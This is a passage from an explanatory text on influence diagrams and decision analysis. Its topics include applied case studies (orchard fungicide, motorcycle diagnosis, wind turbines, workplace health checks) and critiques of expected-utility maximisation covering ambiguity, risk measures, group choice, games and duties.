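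These costs set a treatment threshold, as in the sore-throat decision. If the fungicide costs $10 per tree and saves one infected tree in five, and losing a tree costs $100, the threshold is 10 / (0.2 × 100) = 0.5. Spraying whenever infection is suspected would waste money on a tree with a 0.3 probability of infection.

The pathologist wrote eight typical cases to test the diagram. In some, the fungicide was worth much less than he had expected, and in one it was barely worth using. After going through the reasoning with the analysts, he decided that his intuition had been wrong. The rule-based system could not have led to this discovery, because its builders adjusted it until it matched his judgement. Henrion and colleagues add that the diagram took somewhat more effort to build than the rule-based system but covered a wider range of cases.

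The pathologist's change of mind shows that an expert can learn the consequences of his own beliefs from the diagram, but not that orchardists who followed the advice made more money. The pathologist also supplied the diagram's numbers, and some of them strongly affected the results. In one case, the weather made cold damage in the region 95 percent likely, but nobody had reported any. He thought that damage would go unreported only 2.5 percent of the time, which lowered the probability of damage to 33 percent. If he had said 10 percent, it would have been 67 percent.

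### The cheapest order for testing parts

Kalagnanam and Henrion studied the order in which a mechanic should test the parts of a faulty motorcycle engine. Let cᵢ be the time in minutes it takes to test part i, and pᵢ the probability that it is the faulty one. The best plan is to test the parts in increasing order of cᵢ / pᵢ and stop after finding the fault.

To see why, take any order and look at two neighbouring parts, j and then k. Let R be the probability that the mechanic reaches them without having found the fault. The expected cost of testing these two parts is

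j first: R × cⱼ + (R − pⱼ) × cₖ

k first: R × cₖ + (R − pₖ) × cⱼ

Swapping them changes nothing before or after, because the mechanic reaches the next part only if both j and k are working. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves pₖcⱼ − pⱼcₖ, so testing j first is cheaper exactly when

cⱼ / pⱼ < cₖ / pₖ

If a part with a higher ratio comes just before one with a lower ratio, swapping the two therefore improves the order. The best order has no such pair, so its parts run from lowest ratio to highest. Ten parts have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but the mechanic only has to do ten divisions and sort the results.

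The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Exactly one part is faulty.
- Each part has a test that shows for certain whether it works.
- The cost of a test does not depend on which tests came before it.
- The mechanic can test the parts in any order.
- The mechanic tests the last part even when it is the only one left, to confirm the fault.

The third assumption fails if, for example, removing one cover exposes two parts, because testing one part then makes testing the other cheaper. Kalagnanam and Henrion cite work by Herbert Simon and Joseph Kadane that gives a similar rule for independent faults and a method for cases where some tests must come before others.

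One mechanic gave these figures for an engine that idles badly because of its carburettor:

| Possible fault | Minutes to test | Probability | Minutes / probability | Mechanic's order | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle speed needs adjusting | 15 | 0.263 | 57 | 1 | 2 |
| Clogged speed jet | 30 | 0.105 | 286 | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | 15 | 0.526 | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| Excess fuel from the pump | 30 | 0.105 | 286 | 4 | 4 |

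The mechanic's order takes 15 + 0.737 × 30 + 0.632 × 15 + 0.105 × 30 ≈ 50 minutes on average. The best order takes 15 + 0.474 × 15 + 0.211 × 30 + 0.105 × 30 ≈ 32 minutes. Most of the difference arises because the mechanic left the air leak until third, although it is the most likely fault and quick to check.

### Would the rule have saved time?

Kalagnanam and Henrion compared the mechanic's order of tests with the rule's order for five symptoms and two mechanics. A third mechanic refused to state any rules, saying that the right tests were obvious from long experience. The rule's order reduced expected time by an average of 16.5 percent for one mechanic and 12 percent for the other, or about 14 percent overall. For some symptoms the mechanic's order was already the best, and for one the rule cut the expected time by half. Henrion and colleagues later put the saving at about 20 percent. Adding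 up the minutes for all the symptoms, instead of averaging the percentages, gives 17 percent.

These savings were calculated from the mechanics' own estimates, since nobody timed any repairs. Given those estimates, the rule is proven to do at least as well as any other order, so the calculations could only show how large its advantage was. The advantage remained when Kalagnanam and Henrion allowed for errors of up to a factor of about 2.5 in the estimates. However, the mechanics' estimates of how long a test takes differed by up to a factor of three, and they disagreed about which faults were most common. One likely reason is that dealers mostly see new motorcycles and independent garages see older ones. A garage that used another garage's probabilities could therefore end up with a poor order.

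Both mechanics agreed that the new orders were practical. One was surprised by the difference but accepted the explanation. The other rejected the new orders because he preferred to follow the chain of cause and effect through the engine. Kalagnanam and Henrion also suggest that mechanics may not be trying to minimise time. A garage that charges by the hour earns more from a slow diagnosis, as long as the customer doesn't find it unreasonable. The mechanics' order might then be good for the garage, while the rule would be better advice for the customer.

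### Generators, research projects and wheat

Engineers soon applied networks to much larger machines. Henrion and colleagues describe GEMS, a prototype that SRI International and the Canadian power company Ontario Hydro developed to diagnose faults in electricity generators. The developers began with rules and certainty factors but ran into difficulties and switched to a Bayesian network with about 1,000 nodes. They had not used probabilistic methods before, but found the network a more natural way to record what the experts knew about causes. The company Knowledge Industries built a similar system for an airline's jet engines.

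R&D Analyst, a commercial program from the early 1990s, helps managers decide which research projects to fund. Regan and Holtzman (2013) describe it in a 1992 paper that was put online in 2013. They explain that a full decision analysis is usually worth its cost only when the stakes are high, because the analyst builds a new diagram for each decision and then discards it. Research projects, however, have enough in common to share a starting diagram. It has five nodes: the decision to fund the project, its technical success, the investment it needs, its commercial contribution if it succeeds, and its *net present value*, which is the value today of its future income minus its future costs. The program then helps the user split these nodes into parts that specialists can judge.

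In one of the paper's examples, a technical task has two hurdles. The team must clear both for the task to succeed, and if it does, the probability of success is 0.85. Suppose the team clears the hurdles with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, the project costs $10 million and success would bring in $30 million. The overall probability of success is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.476, so the project is worth 0.476 × 30 − 10, or about $4.3 million. If the company could spend $4 million on the first hurdle and stop if the team didn't clear it, it would save the other $6 million one time in five, and the project would be worth about $5.5 million. The starting diagram leaves out this option because it has only one decision. Regan and Holtzman were working on sequences of decisions, including a system for managing risk on offshore oil platforms, but this work was still at the research stage. Their paper explains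 how R&D Analyst works but does not report whether the companies that used it chose better projects.

MIDAS, a Danish prototype from the 1990s, advises farmers on when to spray winter wheat against mildew and how much to use. Existing programs recommended spraying once the disease reached a certain level. Jensen and Jensen (2013) argue that this can be too late, because a smaller dose might have worked earlier, or unnecessary, because the disease might have died out by itself. Their influence diagram has a spraying decision for roughly every week until the harvest, so it can recommend waiting a week and looking again, which a model with a single decision cannot.

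The prototype had two problems. Denmark had plenty of field trial data on how farmers treated a crop and what it yielded, but the diagram also needed probabilities for the steps in between. The diagram was also too large to solve. A farmer sees how many plants have symptoms but not how much of the leaf area is diseased, so all the earlier observations and treatments remain relevant. Jensen and Jensen made the diagram solvable by assuming that the latest observation makes the earlier ones irrelevant, although they knew this was incorrect.

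The utilities in MIDAS are the cost of spraying and the value of the grain lost to disease. Public concern about pesticides in drinking water was one reason for the project. But the diagram includes no cost for pollution, so MIDAS recommends less spraying only when that saves the farmer money.

### Small wind turbines in Mexico

The Mexican government subsidises household electricity up to a monthly limit. Households that use more lose the subsidy and can pay up to four times as much per kilowatt-hour (kWh). Borunda, de la Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Technical assessment of small-scale wind power for residential use in Mexico*, built an influence diagram to estimate whether a small wind turbine would cover the excess. They used local wind data, the turbines' power curves and one year of monthly consumption figures for heavy users in eight cities. These are the results for four of them:

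| City | Average monthly excess (kWh) | Expected output, 5 kW turbine | Chance of covering the excess | Expected output, 10 kW turbine | Chance of covering the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parras | 159 | 874 | 78% | 1,416 | 81% |
| Chihuahua | 100 | 296 | 49% | 435 | 65% |
| San Luis Rio | 1,210 | 726 | 60% | 1,147 | 64% |
| Tampico | 1,280 | 526 | 30% | 812 | 38% |

Borunda and colleagues use San Luis Rio to show why averages can mislead. A turbine's expected output there is below the average excess consumption, but consumption varies so much that the turbine would probably cover the excess in most months.

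However, the probabilities themselves are doubtful. In Chihuahua, the smaller turbine produces almost three times the average excess, yet its estimated chance of covering the excess is only 49 percent. This is partly because the model treats the wind as if it blew at one speed for a whole month. Suppose a turbine produces 2 kW half of the time and nothing the rest. Windy and calm hours average out, so it will produce about 720 kWh in most months. Under the model, it would instead have an even chance of producing 1,440 kWh or nothing.

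The diagram also cannot show whether to buy a turbine, because its utilities are in kWh and do not include the turbine's price. On that measure, the larger turbine is always better. Borunda and colleagues leave the economics to later work, but they cite a 2019 study of 18 sites in Mexico City that included costs and found a net gain at only two.

### Cutting the cost of workplace health checks

Spanish employers have to offer health checks, and these often include general tests that have little to do with the job. Gerassis, Abad and colleagues (2019), in *A comparative analysis of health surveillance strategies*, studied 2,453 examinations of office workers who use computer screens. Of these workers, 511 had a medical disorder, most often a muscle, bone or eye problem. The researchers used an influence diagram to compare the full examination with shorter ones:

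| Examination | Minutes | Dollars | Total "cost" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 35 | 16.73 | 51.73 |
| Without the blood count | 31 | 11.49 | 42.49 |
| Shortest | 17 | 6.80 | 23.80 |

The shortest examination lowers the dollar cost by 59 percent. It lowers the combined total of dollars and minutes by 54 percent, but that total values a minute at one dollar. The total also includes staff time twice, because the dollar figures already cover it, at about 42 cents a minute for a doctor.

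A more serious problem is that the diagram includes only costs. It assigns no value to finding a disease, so it would rate having no examination as the best choice. The researchers chose which tests to keep by judging which were relevant to the risks of screen work, and the diagram only added up the prices. For example, the shortest examination leaves out the electrocardiogram, although heart and circulation problems were among the four most common kinds of disorder. Gerassis and colleagues reasonably argue that finding such problems should be left to ordinary medical care, but the diagram provides no evidence for this.

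Whether to drop a test depends on what it finds. The blood count costs $5.24 per person. If it revealed a treatable illness in one worker in 1,000, each illness found would cost about $5,240, so the test would be worth its price only if finding that illness was worth more than that.

### Putting a price on health

*Cost-effectiveness analysis* includes both sides by setting a price on health. Let λ be the most that a health service will pay for one additional quality-adjusted life year (QALY). The *net monetary benefit* of a treatment is then

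Net monetary benefit = λ × QALYs − cost

In an influence diagram, one utility node holds the QALYs, another holds the cost, and a super-value node combines them with this formula. The program then solves the diagram as usual.

Suppose that drug A costs $2,000 and cures 60 percent of patients, while drug B costs $12,000 and cures 80 percent. A cured patient can expect 8 QALYs. Any other patient can expect 5 and needs hospital care that costs $5,000. On average, drug A then gives 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8 QALYs and costs $2,000 + 0.4 × $5,000 = $4,000 per patient.

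| Drug | Expected QALYs | Expected cost | Net benefit if λ = $10,000 | Net benefit if λ = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 | $4,000 | $64,000 | $132,000 |
| B | 7.4 | $13,000 | $61,000 | $135,000 |

Drug B gives 0.6 more QALYs than drug A for $9,000 more, or $15,000 per additional QALY. The health service should choose A if λ is below $15,000 and B if it is above. Giving no drug is never the best choice, because it costs more than drug A ($5,000) and yields fewer QALYs (5).

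A diagram is more useful when there are several decisions. Suppose that a $1,000 test shows whether drug A will work for a patient, and that drug B cures everyone whom A would cure. Doctors can then give A to the 60 percent who will respond and B to the rest. This cures 80 percent of patients, the same as giving everyone B, but at a lower average cost of $8,000. The health service should now give everyone A if λ is below about $6,700 and use the test otherwise, but it should never give everyone B. An analysis that compared only the two drugs would miss the best option when λ is above that threshold.

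The net benefit of each strategy is a straight line in λ, so an analyst can report the range of λ over which each strategy is best and let the health service choose λ. If the budget is fixed, λ should reflect what the money could achieve elsewhere. Suppose $10,000 spent on other patients would gain them one QALY. Switching one patient from drug A to drug B would then gain that patient 0.6 QALYs, but the other patients would lose 0.9.

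### Do people who use it make better decisions?

Analysts have solved many such models. The studies of turbines and health checks used real data, but neither reports that a household or an employer acted on the results. Terho and colleagues (2026) cite many recent diagrams in areas such as environmental management and software development, but their own experiments measure how fast a computer can solve a diagram.

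Henrion and colleagues wrote in 1991 that many large corporations routinely applied decision analysis to scheduling, expansion and research. This use shows that managers thought the method was worth paying for, which is weaker evidence of its value than improved results would be. Even if the companies that used it were more successful, that may be because successful companies can more easily afford analysts.

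The benefit for a large investment is hard to measure because the company makes the decision once and never finds out what the other option would have earned. Repeated decisions are much easier to test. For each engine that idles badly, a garage could choose at random between the mechanic's order and the calculated one, and time the work. If the mechanic's estimates are right, about 30 engines in each group would usually be enough to detect the 18-minute difference.

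## What does maximising expected utility leave out?

Timing a garage's repairs would show whether a new order of tests saves time on average, but not whether average time is the right thing to minimise. Critics of expected utility make a similar point about the whole method, arguing that a program can calculate correctly and still recommend something a thoughtful person would reject. The fault may lie in the network, the utility function or the rule of maximising, and a builder can often fix the network and the utility function without giving up the rule.

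### When nobody knows the probabilities

A Bayesian network needs a probability in every cell of its tables, even where the expert has little idea what it should be. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that reasonable people do not treat such probabilities like known odds. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and a winning bet on a randomly drawn ball pays $100.

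| Choice | Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 1/3 |
| First | Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| Second | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Second | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people Ellsberg asked preferred "red" in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. No probabilities fit both answers, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. The answers also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Both bets in each choice pay the same if the ball is yellow, so that outcome should not affect either preference. According to Ellsberg, Savage himself gave these answers and stood by them after thinking them over.

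Ellsberg proposed that people give some weight to their best estimate and some to the worst case:

Value of a bet = ρ × (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest possible expected utility)

Here ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate. With a ρ of 0.5, a utility of 1 for a win, and a best estimate that all three colours are equally common, "red" is worth 1/3 and "black" 1/6, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/2. The formula therefore reproduces the common answers.

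Howard Raiffa replied with an argument about a coin toss. Suppose a person takes the "red" bet if the coin lands heads and the "black or yellow" bet if it lands tails. Whatever the ball's colour, exactly one side of the coin wins, so the chance of winning is one half. The same is true of a coin toss between the two rejected bets. Someone who strictly prefers both of the first two bets to the rejected ones therefore seems committed to preferring one even chance of $100 to another. Ellsberg answered that adding the coin changes the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports another explanation, by Al-Najjar and Weinstein. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet often knows something the other side does not, and people may suspect the same of the urn bets.

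### Choosing with a set of probabilities

Those who side with Ellsberg can represent beliefs by a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions rather than just one. *Strategy Selection in Influence Diagrams using Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) describes a *credal network* as a collection of Bayesian networks that share a graph but have different probability tables. A credal set can come from an expert who gives probability ranges, or from data. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) builds one from relative likelihoods, which measure how well each model explains the data compared with the best-fitting model.

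Each option now has a range of expected utilities, so "choose the highest" may not have an answer. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several replacements, including the first three below:

- *Γ-maximin* (gamma-maximin): choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.
- *E-admissibility*: allow any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set.
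- *Maximality*: reject an option only if some other option is better under every distribution.
- *Interval dominance*: reject an option only if another's lowest expected utility is above its highest.

Suppose a patient has either a bacterial or a viral infection, and the doctor knows only that the probability of a bacterial infection is between 0.2 and 0.8. Drug A yields 10 units of utility if the infection is bacterial and none if it is viral. Drug B does the reverse, and drug C yields 4 units in either case. Drug D is identical to A except that it yields one unit less in either case.

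| Drug | Expected gain | Γ-maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 to 8 | Reject | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| B | 2 to 8 | Reject | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| C | 4 | Choose | Reject | Allow | Allow |
| D | 1 to 7 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Allow |

Drug C is never the best at any probability, because either A or B always gains at least 5, but neither beats it at every probability. Drug D is always worse than A, yet interval dominance keeps it because their ranges overlap. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that the first three rules reduce to maximising expected utility when the set contains only one distribution.

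Interval dominance is the crudest of the four but the easiest to compute. In *Decision Making with Interval Influence Diagrams*, Breese and Fertig (2013) solve a diagram once, tracking only the upper and lower bounds on each option's value. They tried this on an oil problem with a choice of no test, a cheap test or a perfect one. With exact probabilities, the best choice was no test. When they gave the probabilities in three nodes a range of 0.01, their method could not reject any of the three testing options. Solving the diagram for all 1,296 combinations of the extreme values still gave "no test" until the range reached 0.10. The two methods agreed on whether to drill at every range.

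Cabañas, Antonucci and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Interval-Valued Influence Diagrams*, developed a faster and more accurate method. They also use intervals to find how far a number can move before the recommended strategy changes. In the original oil problem, suppose the wildcatter is unsure how likely the site is to be dry but thinks that wet and soaking sites occur in a ratio of three to two. Testing, then drilling unless the test shows no structure, is the best strategy for any probability of a dry site between about 0.46 and 0.68, so a geologist's estimate of "between 0.5 and 0.6" is precise enough to determine the strategy. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, E-admissibility also allows drilling without a test. Γ-maximin selects the test because its expected value is at least 10.4 thousand dollars, compared with at least 2 thousand for drilling immediately.

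These rules can also lead to odd choices. The Encyclopedia describes an example by Adam Elga with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails, so taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Each bet alone has an expected value between −10 and 15, depending on the coin's bias, so a person who applies Γ-maximin to one bet at a time will refuse both. Comparing whole strategies in advance avoids this, because taking both bets is better than refusing both whatever the probability of heads.

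Free information can also do harm. Suppose X is a claim you know nothing about, and a friend writes the true one of "X" and "not X" on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. If the coin lands with "X" showing, it landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so your probability of heads widens from exactly one half to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same happens if "not X" is showing. Philosophers call this *dilation*. Before looking, you would accept a bet that wins 11 on heads and loses 10 on tails. After looking, under Γ-maximin you would refuse it whichever side was showing, so you would have done better not to look.

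Ambiguity about probabilities undermines the single numbers in the network's tables but leaves its graph intact. Replacing those numbers with ranges also means replacing the rule of maximising expected utility. That is hard to justify if the advice is the same throughout the range, so builders can check whether it is before making the change.

### Caring about more than the average

In Ellsberg's example the odds are unknown, but Maurice Allais found a difficulty in 1953 that arises even when they are known. He asked people to make two choices:

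| Option | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 2A | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 2B | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people choose 1A and 2B. If nothing has a utility of 0, choosing 1A means that

u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m), or 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m)

Choosing 2B means exactly the reverse, so no utility function fits both choices, however averse to risk the person is.

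Savage thought that people should correct such choices. If the choices are set out as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option the person takes. Only tickets 1 to 11 make a difference, and for these both choices are the same, offering either $1 million for certain or $5 million unless ticket 1 comes up.

A defender of the common answers can reply that winning nothing is worse for someone who turned down a certain million. An analyst can include that regret by giving the two ways of winning nothing different utilities, which removes the contradiction. But if any feeling about a gamble can count as part of its outcome, almost any pattern of choices will satisfy the axioms, and the analyst can no longer use them to identify mistakes.

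Some analysts change the aim instead. *Conditional value-at-risk* is the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 20 percent. A *chance constraint* caps the probability of a bad result. Terho and colleagues show how to add both to an influence diagram, and note that conditional value-at-risk is already standard in finance. These are the results for four strategies in the oil problem, in thousands of dollars:

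| Strategy | Average profit | Average of worst 20% | Chance of losing 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, drill unless no structure | 22.5 | −80 | 20% |
| Drill without a test | 20 | −70 | 50% |
| Test, drill only after a closed structure | 11 | −27.5 | 5% |
| Neither test nor drill | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The wildcatter walks away if the goal is to maximise the average of the worst 20 percent of outcomes. If the goal is to maximise average profit with at most a 10 percent chance of losing 70 or more, the wildcatter chooses the third strategy. With the exponential utility function, that strategy was best only for a narrow range of risk tolerances.

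Critics see the cap as irrational because applying it before and after the test can lead to conflicting decisions. Before the test, the third strategy has a 5 percent chance of a large loss, which is within the cap. Once the test shows a closed structure, the chance that the site is dry is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21 percent. If the wildcatter then applies the same cap again, drilling is unacceptable and the money for the test was wasted. A person who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes's rule avoids this problem because the best plan before the test is still the best after it. The cap also allows a risk of 9.9 percent but rules out one of 10.1 percent, however much profit is at stake.

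Defenders can answer that the limit often comes from someone else. A lender may insist on it, or a board may find it easier to agree on a maximum chance of insolvency than on a utility function. The wildcatter can avoid the conflict by applying the limit once, to the whole strategy, and then keeping to the plan. Meeting the limit seems a legitimate aim when it is a condition of doing business, but the limit is harder to justify as a statement of what the wildcatter wants.

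A curved utility function can express ordinary dislike of risk, but Allais's choices and caps on risk both challenge the rule of maximising expected utility, though not the Bayesian network itself.

### What the model does not contain

Taken literally, Savage's theory requires a person to choose one plan for their whole life, covering everything that might happen. Savage thought this absurd, and assumed that people apply the theory to isolated problems, which he called *small worlds*. Every influence diagram describes a small world, and no axiom provides a way to check whether the diagram's builder included the right things.

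In one of Savage's examples, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. Suppose each egg in the omelette is worth 1 and the sixth is good with probability 0.9. Breaking it into the bowl is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, because a rotten egg would ruin the rest. Throwing it away is worth 5. In a diagram with only these two options, breaking the egg into the bowl has the higher expected utility. But the cook could first break the egg into a saucer. If having to wash the saucer reduces the value by 0.1, this option is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 = 5.8.

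A value-of-information calculation cannot reveal an option missing from the diagram, because it compares only the options the builder has entered. In the two-option diagram, knowing whether the egg is good is worth 0.5, so the cook might pay for a way to check it. Thinking of the saucer is worth 0.4, but the calculation does not show this. The calculation also overstates the value of checking the egg, which falls to 0.1 once the saucer is available.

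Missing outcomes cause a similar problem. Suppose a network contains two equally common diseases, which produce a certain finding with probabilities 0.01 and 0.0001. After the finding, the network gives the first disease a probability of 0.99. Suppose also that one patient in 100 has a third disease, which produces the finding 90 percent of the time. The correct probability of the third disease is then about 0.64, but the network will always give it 0, so a test for that disease would appear worthless.

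Henrion and colleagues accept that every model is incomplete. They judge a possible addition by whether it could change the recommendation, but the builder can apply that test only to things they have thought of. To allow for diseases the builder hasn't thought of, the model can include an "other disease" state, but the builder then has to specify how often an unknown disease produces each finding. A program can also warn the user when the findings are improbable under every listed disease, but the warning needs careful calibration because any long list of findings is improbable.

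Cox observes that current AI systems are usually least trustworthy in novel situations, and recommends causal models because knowledge of causes can carry over to new conditions. Such models help when familiar causes combine in a new way, but not when the cause itself is missing from the model.

This objection counts against the network and the list of options. Maximising expected utility still finds the best option on the list, but that option may be a poor one.

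### One decision for several people

Expected utility theory assumes one set of beliefs and one utility function. A board of directors may have neither. Suppose three directors rank three projects X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. These preferences form a cycle, as in a money pump, so no utility function can represent them.

In 1955, John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of adding people's utilities. He proved that if the preferences of the group and each of its members satisfy the expected utility axioms, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem does not provide the weights, so someone still has to decide how much one person's gain counts against another's loss.

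Harsanyi's result also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose a shopkeeper and a resident are considering a new road:

| | Probability of heavy traffic | Utility if heavy | Utility if light | Expected utility of the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 0.9 | 1 | −5 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 0.1 | −5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Two people may both want a road built, even though a diagram that averages their probabilities and utilities gives the road a lower expected utility than not building it. The diagram isn't obviously wrong, since they agree about the road only because they disagree about the traffic, and one of them will probably be surprised by how much there is. Anyone who builds a diagram from a panel's probabilities and a committee's utilities should still check for cases where the result contradicts a preference everyone shares.

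Maximising expected utility can also leave out fairness. Suppose a hospital has one kidney for two patients, Ann and Ben, and each would gain 10 QALYs from it. Giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it have the same expected total, but many people think the toss is fairer. Giving equal outcomes a higher utility does not help, since only one patient can get the kidney. The hospital could instead favour equal *expected* gains, for example by adding up the square roots of each patient's expected QALYs. The toss then scores 2√5 ≈ 4.5, and giving the kidney to Ann scores √10 ≈ 3.2. But whoever wins the toss, the same formula then scores another toss higher than handing over the kidney, so a hospital that followed it would never hand the kidney over.

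A sensible solution is to treat "Ann received the kidney after a fair draw" as a better outcome than "Ann simply received it". The hospital can then maximise expected utility as usual, although its utility function is no longer a sum of the patients' gains. Conflicts between people therefore cause the most problems for the utility function. They also affect the Bayesian network when people's beliefs differ, but they affect the rule of maximising expected utility only if outcomes must be described without mentioning fairness.

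### Opponents who also choose

An ordinary influence diagram treats other people's choices as chance nodes. That can fail when they respond to the decision maker's strategy. Suppose a factory can dump waste illegally and a regulator can inspect it. Each chooses without seeing what the other does. Each cell gives the factory's utility and then the regulator's:

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
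|---|---|---|
| Factory complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Factory dumps | −6, −1 | 4, −5 |

The regulator's records show dumping on 10 percent of days. With dumping as a chance node, inspecting has an expected utility of −1 and not inspecting has 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, so the diagram's optimal policy is never to inspect. Once the factory notices, it will dump every day, giving the regulator a utility of −5 each time. If the regulator updates the probability to 1, the optimal policy becomes inspecting every day. The factory then complies, so the inspections are wasted and the probability is wrong again, because the factory's behaviour depends on the regulator's policy.

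Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extend the diagram to such problems. Every decision node and utility node belongs to a particular agent, while the chance nodes work as before. Here the factory and the regulator each have one decision node and one utility node, and each utility node has arrows from both decisions. A solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies σ from which no agent can gain by changing only their own:

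EUₐ(σ) ≥ EUₐ(σ with a's strategy replaced by any other), for every agent a

In this game both sides have to randomise. The regulator will do so only if inspecting and not inspecting have the same expected utility, so −1 = −5q, where q is the probability of dumping, and q = 0.2. The factory will do so only if 4(1 − r) − 6r = 0, where r is the probability of an inspection, so r = 0.4. A heavier fine would lower the equilibrium inspection rate but not the dumping rate, because q depends only on the regulator's utilities.

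An equilibrium strategy is not always the best one to recommend. If the regulator could publicly commit to inspecting on 45 percent of days, dumping would give the factory an expected utility of −0.5, so the factory would comply. The regulator's average cost would be 0.45 instead of 1.

Some games are not circular. In Koller and Milch's main example, Alice considers poisoning a tree that blocks her view of the ocean. Her neighbour Bob, who owns the tree, can see whether it is sick and decide whether to call a tree doctor. Once Bob has seen the tree's condition, knowing Alice's strategy would not help him predict whether it will survive, but Alice does need to know his strategy. A program can therefore find Bob's best policy first, turn it into a chance node and then solve Alice's decision.

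Koller and Milch call this kind of dependence *strategic relevance* and show how to read it from the graph. Observing a move does not always remove the dependence. In a card game, for example, a player who sees an opponent's bet still needs to know the opponent's strategy to judge what the bet reveals about the card.

The diagrams can also be far smaller than a game tree. Koller and Milch describe landowners along a new road who each know something private about their plot and see only what their nearest neighbours to the north have built. If there are 20 owners, each with one private yes/no fact and a choice of two things to build, the full tree has 2⁴⁰ paths, more than a trillion. The diagram needs only 20 chance nodes and 20 decision nodes, plus the utilities.

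*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) notes that every multi-agent influence diagram has at least one Nash equilibrium. Some diagrams have many, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not determine which one the players will reach. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) adapt methods from game theory for discarding the less rational equilibria.

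A decision analyst can still treat an opponent as a chance node if there is good evidence of how the opponent behaves and the opponent will not adapt. This is often reasonable for a single decision against a stranger. Otherwise the network needs decision nodes for everyone involved. Each agent still maximises expected utility in equilibrium, but maximising one agent's expected utility is no longer enough to determine what that agent should do.

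### Duties and rights

Some considerations are not supposed to be traded off against others. If a competent adult refuses a blood transfusion, doctors should not give it, however large the medical benefit. A utility function, by contrast, lets a large enough gain in one thing outweigh a loss in any other.

A builder could try to protect the patient's right with a large penalty, as Bielza and colleagues do for a reactor that the regulator will not license. That works when the facts are certain, but when they are uncertain, a penalty large enough to rule out every trade also makes tiny risks decisive. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a transfusion worth 10 units, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have refused one in writing. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty is 1, so the doctors should go ahead. But a benefit above 1,000 would then justify overriding a refusal they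 knew about. With a penalty of a million, the expected penalty is 1,000, so the doctors should let the patient die, even though the patient probably never refused.

The better reply is to make the duty a constraint. The small trees that Smith, Holtzman and Matheson use in place of tables can do this by leaving out an option wherever it is forbidden. The program then maximises over the remaining options. Comparing the solutions with and without the constraint shows how much it lowers the expected payoff, so a regulator can see the loss without treating the rule as negotiable. In the oil problem, the 10 percent cap on large losses reduced average profit from $22,500 to $11,000.

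Constraints can also represent duties that concern a person's own conduct. Suppose a doctor could prevent two colleagues from breaching their patients' confidentiality by breaching one patient's confidentiality first. If the utility node counts breaches, maximising expected utility favours the doctor's breach, since one breach is fewer than two, but a constraint on the doctor's own decision would rule it out.

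Constraints are still hard to apply under uncertainty. If doctors may give a transfusion only when the chance that the patient has refused one is below 5 percent, they will treat a patient for whom it is 4 percent. If they treat 100 such patients, and the refusals are independent, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one of them had refused. Someone has to decide whether the limit applies to each patient or to the hospital's whole policy, and decision theory doesn't settle that.

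Duties do not change the Bayesian network. Rights often do not belong in the utility function, and duties limit the decision-maker to maximising expected utility among permitted actions.

### The cost of thinking

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that real people cannot maximise expected utility. They do not know all their options, cannot foresee all the consequences and have limited time to calculate. Under his theory of *bounded rationality*, people *satisfice*, which means they search until they find an option that is good enough. Computers calculate faster than people, but exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, and people still have to build the model.

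Eric Horvitz, who studied decisions under limited computation in the 1980s, replied that thinking is itself an action with benefits and drawbacks. Henrion and colleagues also say a utility function can include computational effort. A program can then estimate whether a longer calculation is worth the delay, just as it estimates the value of a medical test.

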